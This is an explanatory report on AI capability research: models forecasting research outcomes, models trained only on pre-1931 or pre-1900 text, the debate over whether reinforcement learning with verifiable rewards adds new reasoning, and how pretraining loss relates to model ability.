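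For comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs in groups of five. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The sample is small, and random guessing would get 29 or more pairs right about 4% of the time. If the best expert on each topic is chosen after seeing the results, the human score rises to 60%.

The result on the full set is much too strong to be luck, but the system could have used a shortcut, such as picking whichever method looked newer, since new methods in published papers usually beat old ones. Wen and colleagues found that it was about as accurate when the older method won. They also attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and this did not mislead the system. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts and measured the system's accuracy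 on the pairs where each shortcut would give the wrong answer. The average was 68.5%, so the system relied on some surface features but not on them alone.

They also built 33 pairs from ideas that nobody had published. The system got 21 of these right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This test guarded best against leaked answers, but its sample was too small to show much.

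It is not clear where the skill came from. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the examples were not enough, and the better or more recent pretraining of GPT-4.1 must have mattered. But 6,000 examples are too many to conclude that fine-tuning only revealed an ability the model already had in full. Training the model on its own written reasoning gave no improvement, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was too poor to learn from. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues had guessed that predicting neuroscience results depends on many weak signals, in which case working step by step would not help much there either.

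Later studies have found similar gains from training on results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models cheap enough to run widely match or beat frontier models at this kind of forecast. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models. Giving a language model knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between its ordering of untried changes and the true order by 0.27 (a perfect ranking would score 1). This could help more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer. When the models chose a fixed number of experiments to run over several rounds, knowledge from the same kind of experiment increased the best improvement they found by 15.8%.

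These results partly support Silver and Sutton, who expect progress to come from systems that learn from the outcomes of their own actions. But here the model got the outcomes as written knowledge and could use them without running the experiments itself.

### A model that stops in 1930

Any test on recent research has to rule out that the answer was in the training data. Training a model only on text from before a certain date should avoid this problem, since the writers could not have known what came next. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest such model they knew of. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

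To measure how well talkie anticipated the future, researchers calculated its loss per byte on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The loss rose for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise in several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed none. The rise is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly worked, but it is a poor measure of foresight, because a description of the Moon landing contains names and words that even an insightful person in 1930 could not have predicted.

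Asking talkie directly about the future doesn't work well either. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, it predicted that a second world war was unlikely, though its answer mentioned "smouldering animosities" and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. It also predicted that steamships in 2026 would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. This prediction reads more like an imitation of Victorian writing about the future than a considered forecast, as one would expect from a predictor with a lot of Victorian text in its training data.

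A programming test gives a better idea of what talkie and smaller models of the same kind could do with something unfamiliar. No one had built an electronic digital computer by 1930, so nothing in their training text was written in a programming language. Levine and colleagues showed them a few short Python programs, then asked for new ones. They gave each model 100 attempts at every problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

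The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they improved slowly as they got bigger. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples in the prompt. In one case, the example was a program that encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

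Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. If so, the model applied an idea in a notation that no one who wrote its training text had seen. But any mathematician of 1930 could have done the same after looking at the examples, so the model did not go beyond what those writers could do.

The researchers also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computation, on web text instead of old text. Talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed about half of the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number skills. Poor transcription of the old pages may explain some of the rest. The Decoder reports that a model trained on standard machine transcriptions of old pages reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions,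 and that simple clean-up raised this to 70%.

### Physics after 1900

For his Machina Mirabilis project, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then gave it prompts about later physics. The model had partial successes on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

Brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal, but the greatest energy an electron can have depends on the light's frequency, not its brightness. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should give the electrons more energy. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1905 by assuming that light delivers its energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency. Nobody writing before 1900 had proposed that explanation, so a model trained only on text from before 1900 that reached it unaided would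 have produced a result that was not in its training text.

The base model preferred classical ideas. We would expect this from the formula for the minimum of the loss, because a physicist writing in 1899 would almost certainly have continued with waves.

The partial successes are hard to interpret because Hla used modern models in later stages of GPT-1900's training. Hla has also expressed doubts about these successes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models had learned from text that describes light as coming in packets, so their answers could favour that way of thinking without mentioning packets.

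The prompts may also help the model, because whoever writes them already knows Einstein's explanation and which facts point to it. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that brighter light does not give the electrons more energy, so a model whose text ends in 1900 has to get that fact from the prompt.

Hla also made a model of the same size with a slightly later cutoff, described in *GPT-1905*, a page posted under the name mhla. It was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. This text covers Max Planck's early work, in which hot objects exchange energy in fixed amounts, but not special relativity or the idea that light itself consists of packets. Planck's work would give the model a closer starting point for explaining the photoelectric effect. If it explained the effect and the earlier model did not, that would suggest it had used a new idea from its training text, provided that both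 had the same prompts and neither had learned from modern models.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder version. He would give a machine all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). The article says Hassabis expects an AI system to pass within the next decade.

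A cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim much better than a cutoff of 1911. Zahavy thinks a language model could not invent the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Einstein published that idea in 1907 and returned to it in 1911, so a complete library of physics up to 1911 would contain it. The model would only have to derive the rest, which Zahavy accepts it could plausibly do.

Besides a cutoff, a fair test would need someone other than the system's developers to choose the discovery, preferably without telling the developers which one it is, so that they can't tune the system towards it. The opening prompt should describe the problem as scientists saw it at the time, without picking out the clues that later proved important. The system should be able to request experiments that were possible at the time and receive the results. Access to results would answer part of Sutton's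 objection that language models cannot find out whether they are wrong, but success with this help would no longer be evidence about pretraining alone.

Talkie and GPT-1900 were unlikely to pass such a test, and their failures are little evidence about larger models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues gave several historical models the same questions. The science scores below are for base models on the harder half of a school-level multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%. The other columns show how often versions tuned to answer questions gave correct information about a historical event beyond what was in the question.

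| Model | Weights | Text ends | School science | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

GPT-1900 did no better than chance at school science, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model of about the same size, scored 51.6%. Some of the difference comes from the style of the questions. On a test of everyday common sense, the smaller historical models improved when the researchers rewrote the questions in old-fashioned prose, and the modern models got worse. But a model that struggles with school science will not develop a successor to Newton's theory of gravity, whatever its training text contains.

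The obvious control would be a network of the same design trained on modern text that covers relativity. If that network can't explain relativity or use it to solve problems, the historical model's failure to invent it shows only that both are too weak. The failure would be much more informative if the modern network handled the subject easily.

Even a much larger historical model would have little physics to learn from. Almost all of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens come from general library books, and only 0.13% come from the papers of the Royal Society. Talkie's developers used only English text, although Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on wrote in German. Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies suggest that a small network may learn almost nothing from material this rare.

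The total supply of old text is limited too. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a GPT-3.5-level model, and they planned a GPT-3-level model for the summer of 2026. Historical models are still years behind ordinary ones.

### How later knowledge gets in

If a model succeeded, somebody would have to show that the answer was not in its training data. Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, and it named Franklin Roosevelt and several of his laws, though it got some dates wrong. The Decoder reports that the training data also contained facts about the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a program meant to detect them. Later facts can get in when, for example, a book from 1925 has a preface from a 1960 edition or a library has recorded the wrong date.

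Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM's training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced both leaks to publications that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The catalogue listed every volume under the year the series started, so later volumes appeared to predate 1913. The same error could let in later scientific findings, because journals are also published in series.

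The low figures in the table's last column are weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM could recall little about most events before their cutoffs, many of which their training text must have covered, so they could also have been trained on text about later events without being able to recall it. Very little leaked text might be enough to affect the results. If one token in a million in talkie's training data came from a later period, that would be 260,000 tokens, about the length of two substantial textbooks on relativity.

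Training a base model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influence. Talkie's developers used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias for this training, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers during reinforcement learning, and they accept that this brought in some modern habits. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They built its example answers from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". Modern models still helped write some of the questions and choose which examples to keep.

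Historical models now exist in other languages too. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for classical Chinese. *Wieszcz-XIX* also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946. A family like this could help detect leaks. If only the models whose text ended after a discovery was published could explain it, they probably learned it by reading. If earlier models could explain it too, researchers would have to search the training text for a leak before crediting the models with the idea.

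Researchers would also need to report the failures, because a model that generates thousands of answers about light will produce some that resemble Einstein's, and a reader who knows his theory can pick those out. Prompts about ideas that turned out to be false, such as the planet Vulcan, would provide a useful comparison. If the model argued for these as readily as for packets of light, it would have shown only that it can argue for whatever idea it is given.

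## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning or draws it out

OpenAI's models were trained with reinforcement learning before they produced new mathematics, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the ability came from predicting text. Reinforcement learning could have taught them new ways to reason, or made them more likely to use ways they had learned in pretraining. Since 2025, researchers have argued about which of these happens, mostly using small models and competition mathematics.

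### Rewarding answers that pass a check

The argument is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, as in the earlier example of ten attempts at 17 × 24. The program can also check code by running tests on it.

A common version, called GRPO, compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

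The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes a solution's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

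AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner. A model trained with RLVR may fail every attempt at a problem, so, as Patel pointed out to Sutton, the training has to begin with a model that sometimes succeeds. This makes it hard to separate what the training adds from what the model could already do.

### Success in k attempts

Researchers try to separate them with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

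pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Given one attempt, both models in the table almost always fail. Given 1,000 attempts, the first almost always succeeds, while the second still almost always fails. If reinforcement learning later makes the first model reliable, it has probably strengthened an ability the model already had. If it makes the second reliable, it is more natural to say that the model has learned a new ability.

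Training can improve pass@1 while making pass@k worse. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 95% of attempts and B in none. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though it can no longer solve B.

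### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern on every benchmark they tried. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained with RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

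In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, the model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. Six versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm gave similar results. They also found that the base model assigned a trained model's solutions to two AIME problems about the same probability as the more typical of its own solutions. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models and that RLVR had only made it easier to sample.

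Distillation trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every k. In this comparison, imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended what a model could solve, though the imitated solutions came from a model that had itself been through reinforcement learning.

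### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model could therefore get a high pass@k just by making many different guesses.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. The researchers tested a base model with 32 billion weights and a version of it trained with RLVR. Another model, with 8 billion weights, judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. By the usual measure, which checks only the answer, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model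 stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the difference was small, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

The checker grades only the final answer, but this can still reward good reasoning indirectly. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, sound solutions are rewarded more often and become more common. But unsound solutions that happen to reach the right answer are rewarded too. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but much of its reasoning was still flawed.

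Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24 out of 25 school problems and five out of six AIME problems. They also saw the curves cross on programming problems, where a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems, so the evidence from programming is mixed.

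### Training for longer

Another objection is that these training runs were too short. Nvidia's ProRL paper argued that most runs stopped after a few hundred steps, before a model had time to find anything new. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, on puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics, and periodically reset part of the training process so that the model would keep trying different solutions.

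Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the result question by question. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. They used 3,404 questions and allowed each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each one. The later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Results for the first attempt and for many attempts could look very different:

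| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Colouring a graph | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts on three tasks, including a version of graph colouring with 20 points. But Wu and colleagues compared eight pairs of models and found more losses than gains in every pair, although the margins were small for the models with 14 billion weights.

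Chance affects these counts. Suppose two models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts. The question will look like a gain 23% of the time and like a loss equally often. Chance should therefore produce about as many apparent gains as losses. It can't explain a ratio of 175 to 48, but it may account for some of the 48.

ProRL also started from a model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, rather than from a base model. The starting model had therefore already learned some of what another company's reinforcement learning had produced, which could have left less for ProRL to add.

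Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that a model's range first shrinks and later grows. The following example uses invented numbers and a simplified form of their formula. At one point in a solution, the model chooses among a familiar step, a better step it rarely takes, and a bad step. The push on each step is its probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average success rate.

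| | Familiar step | Better step | Bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Probability early in training | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Push early in training | +0.120 | +0.007 | −0.127 |
| Probability later | 98.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Push later | −0.002 | +0.005 | −0.003 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the bad step to the familiar one. Once the model almost always takes the familiar step, the average success rate is slightly above 50%, so the familiar step is worse than average and training starts to favour the better one. But this only works if the model sometimes takes the better step. If it does so in 1% of attempts, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts will include that step. If it does so in one attempt in a million, it could train for a very long time without trying it.

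Measurements during training do not clearly show this order. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-weight model for 300 steps. On the 2025 AIME and on Minerva, its range was slightly wider partway through and narrower at the end. On a set of olympiad problems, gains over the starting model fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61. A supporter of the two-stage account could answer that 300 steps is too few to reach the second stage. Settling this would require measuring the same model's pass@k throughout a much longer run.

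### Problems the model has never solved

A model can make progress even as its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model which solves a problem in one attempt out of eight is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. Only problems that the model has not yet solved can therefore raise pass@256. More training on a problem it already solves this often can make its solutions less varied and so harm its performance on other problems.

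The researchers tracked a model with 7 billion weights through ordinary RLVR. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The model could learn from these problems because each wrong answer here received a reward of −1, which was not compared with the rewards for other attempts in the group. Training therefore made the failed solutions less likely and left more probability for others.

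The best method that Chen and colleagues found raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 of the 30 problems to 19. Yao and colleagues tested the same base model with the same number of attempts, and it solved 14. The gain of three problems is not much larger than the two-problem difference between the teams' measurements of the base model.

A larger gain comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They worked with five models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and repeated this procedure three times for each:

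1. Give the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find out which ones it solves rarely or never.
2. Fine-tune it on 20 to 43 of those problems, with solutions written by a teacher model.
3. Apply RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty.

Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed a test problem 256 times in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models also failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

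The teacher's solutions make it impossible to credit the gain to reinforcement learning alone. There were few of them, but they covered the kind of problem on which RLVR has nothing to reinforce, and Cai and colleagues did not report results for training on the solutions without reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models, which Wen and colleagues had trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 15% of a fairly easy benchmark with one attempt per problem. The test conditions may have lowered its score, perhaps by cutting its answers short. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

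A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model with a success rate of up to about 1.2% could plausibly fail all 256 attempts by bad luck.

### A few different choices

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a model's choices reinforcement learning changes. It used a base model with 4 billion weights, whose success rate on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after RLVR. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's most probable token whenever the two models' most probable tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens, or about 250 in a typical solution, raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%.

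The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with "Alright" and write the rest itself, its success rate rose to 13.2%. That increase was about a third of the full gain. One ordinary word can't have taught the model any mathematics, so this part of the gain was elicitation. The word probably led it to write a longer and more careful kind of solution that it already knew how to produce.

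The later replacements are harder to interpret because even a few could supply the extra skill, just as a beginner at chess would play much better if a grandmaster chose one move in 25. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same effect. Nor did power sampling, a method that favours whole solutions to which the base model already gives a high probability. It raised the success rate on an easier benchmark from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RLVR, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Reinforcement learning must therefore do more than make the base model's likely solutions even likelier, at least for these models and with solutions limited to 8,192 tokens.

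*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studies a narrower question and favours the other side. It reports that RLVR improved arithmetic by changing the model's output probabilities, and did not reshape how the network internally represents errors in its working.

### Combining old skills into new solutions

A model could also build new solutions from skills it already has. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so it will nearly always fail even with 1,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem about 59% of the time, even though the base model could already do each step occasionally.

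Early tests of this idea were discouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a different strategy from the training problems.

Later experiments had more success when the training included combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to one became part of the next, then tested the models on chains of three. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement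 learning, the models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with structures they had not seen in training.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways only if the model has already seen examples of combining them. Models that had seen worked examples with two parts learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five. Models that had the separate skills but no examples of combining them did not improve at all. The paper acknowledges that another team did teach combination through reinforcement learning without such examples, so the condition may not be general. Even if it is, a large base model would seldom lack examples, because ordinary human text is full of arguments that combine several steps.

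*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest report of new solutions. A base model rewarded for each correct step, not just the final answer, came to solve more than 90% of a set of reasoning problems. Some of its solutions were valid but differed from the reference solutions. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions nobody showed the model during that training. But someone has to know what counts as a correct step before a program can reward it, which is a serious limitation for problems that nobody has solved.

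The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. Thirty-two attempts is a small number for this comparison, since base models in other studies sometimes needed hundreds to match the models trained with reinforcement learning.

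All these experiments are small compared with the work of the leading companies. The models have between 1 and 32 billion weights, whereas GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, and several of the training sets contain fewer than 20,000 problems. A larger base model might produce useful steps that a small one never produces, which would give reinforcement learning more to reinforce. It might equally be so capable already that reinforcement learning adds less. Yue and colleagues describe their finding as a limit of current methods, and they think more training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome it.

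### What each answer would mean for human text

Yue and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily weaken the case that language models will surpass people. If reinforcement learning only draws out reasoning already in the base model, the model acquired that reasoning by predicting text. This would support Yudkowsky's argument that prediction rewards methods that work, and count against the idea that pretraining leaves a model with only the habits of typical writers. It would also fit Hubinger and colleagues' guess that later training mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

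If reinforcement learning adds new reasoning, people who expect imitation to stop near human level may be right about imitation but wrong about current AI systems, which aren't trained by imitation alone. This would support Sutton's emphasis on learning from experience but count against his objection to starting from human text, since RLVR depends on that start.

The two answers differ partly in degree. Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so strictly speaking it can already produce any solution. Yue and colleagues add that even random typing would eventually produce a correct one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability of typing a particular 300-token solution at random is about 1 in 10^1,410. A base model that writes a correct solution once in a million attempts is already far more likely to succeed than random typing,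 and raising its success rate to one in two is a tiny improvement by comparison. But that improvement can still turn a solution nobody would ever see into one the model writes on request.

The dispute is about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems its base model cannot, so neither answer would show that a model has gone beyond human knowledge. People had already solved all the competition problems. A model could learn to reason in ways its base model could not and still be far below the best mathematicians. If the base model were good enough, a model could also surpass them using only reasoning the base model already had.

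These experiments would also support Yudkowsky's argument less if the base model had trained partly on text written by earlier models, as recent base models do. For a cleaner test, researchers would need to repeat them on a large base model whose training text predates language models.

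## The record of the strongest models

The leading companies train far larger models than those experiments used. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how well their successive base models predict text, as part of a discussion about using this measure, called the loss, to set limits on AI development. We can compare those figures with what the finished models can do. During 2026, models answered mathematical questions that people had been unable to answer for decades.

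### Lower loss and new abilities

OpenAI measured the models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. Pachocki matched three of the loss values to what the models could do. The percentages assume natural logarithms, as before.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
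| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| The model that began solving open problems | 0.76 | 47% | New mathematics |

Pachocki's clearest example of an ability that pretraining created and later training elicited is chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4 could already reason productively this way, which led OpenAI to draw the ability out deliberately and build its reasoning models. Pachocki grants that newer methods can blur the line between pretraining and later training. He expects more new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would give the right token an average probability of around 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

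The mathematical results fit this account fairly well. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models were also trained with reinforcement learning, but the groundbreaking results began only with the model at 0.76. Pachocki does not name those results or explain how else this model differed from the one before it. If it also had more reinforcement learning or more time to reason, the lower loss does not explain all of the improvement. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's description of what happened, but asks how much of the link between loss and mathematical ability arises because everything improves over time.

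Pachocki reported the loss on code because OpenAI relies on that measure most to judge its pretraining, but he notes that it would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. He also notes that a newer model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code for reasons that have little to do with mathematics, such as having seen more programs in the same style.

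Another problem is that nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code, which is the lowest loss a model could reach on it. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed a quarter of GPT-4's divergence if that entropy were 0.3, and nearly half if it were 0.6. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that minimum. That would help explain why such a small change accompanied new mathematics, but it is hard to test without knowing the minimum.

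His most important caveat here is that the loss misses the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning.

### Models with the same loss

Mowshowitz's objection was that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more capable. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, soon supplied figures that make the objection more precise. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. He compared the losses with Anthropic's internal version of an index from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

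| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

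Pretraining also matters. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, but it scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan acknowledged that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it out in the chain of thought.

So the loss alone does not determine what a finished model can do. But this doesn't refute Pachocki's claim about elicitation. If o3's later training only drew out reasoning that its base model already had, we would still see a large rise in the score with no change in the loss. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need experiments like those on pass@k.

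Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning depend partly on what developers train for, and better general reasoning cannot explain all of them.

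The flat stretch in OpenAI's graph may also be partly an artefact. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 950, their losses per token are 0.90 and about 0.95. A change to longer tokens can therefore hide an improvement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries the graph's whole shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

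### The fall in loss during 2026

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the same OpenAI figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second. The researcher Sebastian Raschka takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a plateau (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

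In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum commenter gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. In gw's account, it failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power within a few months. OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though AI contributed to the design of the most recent models.

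The timing gives some support to Pachocki's view. Reinforcement learning raised the capability scores while the loss barely changed, but OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematical results came after the loss had started to fall again. Better pretraining may have given reinforcement learning more to work with, in which case their contributions can't be separated.

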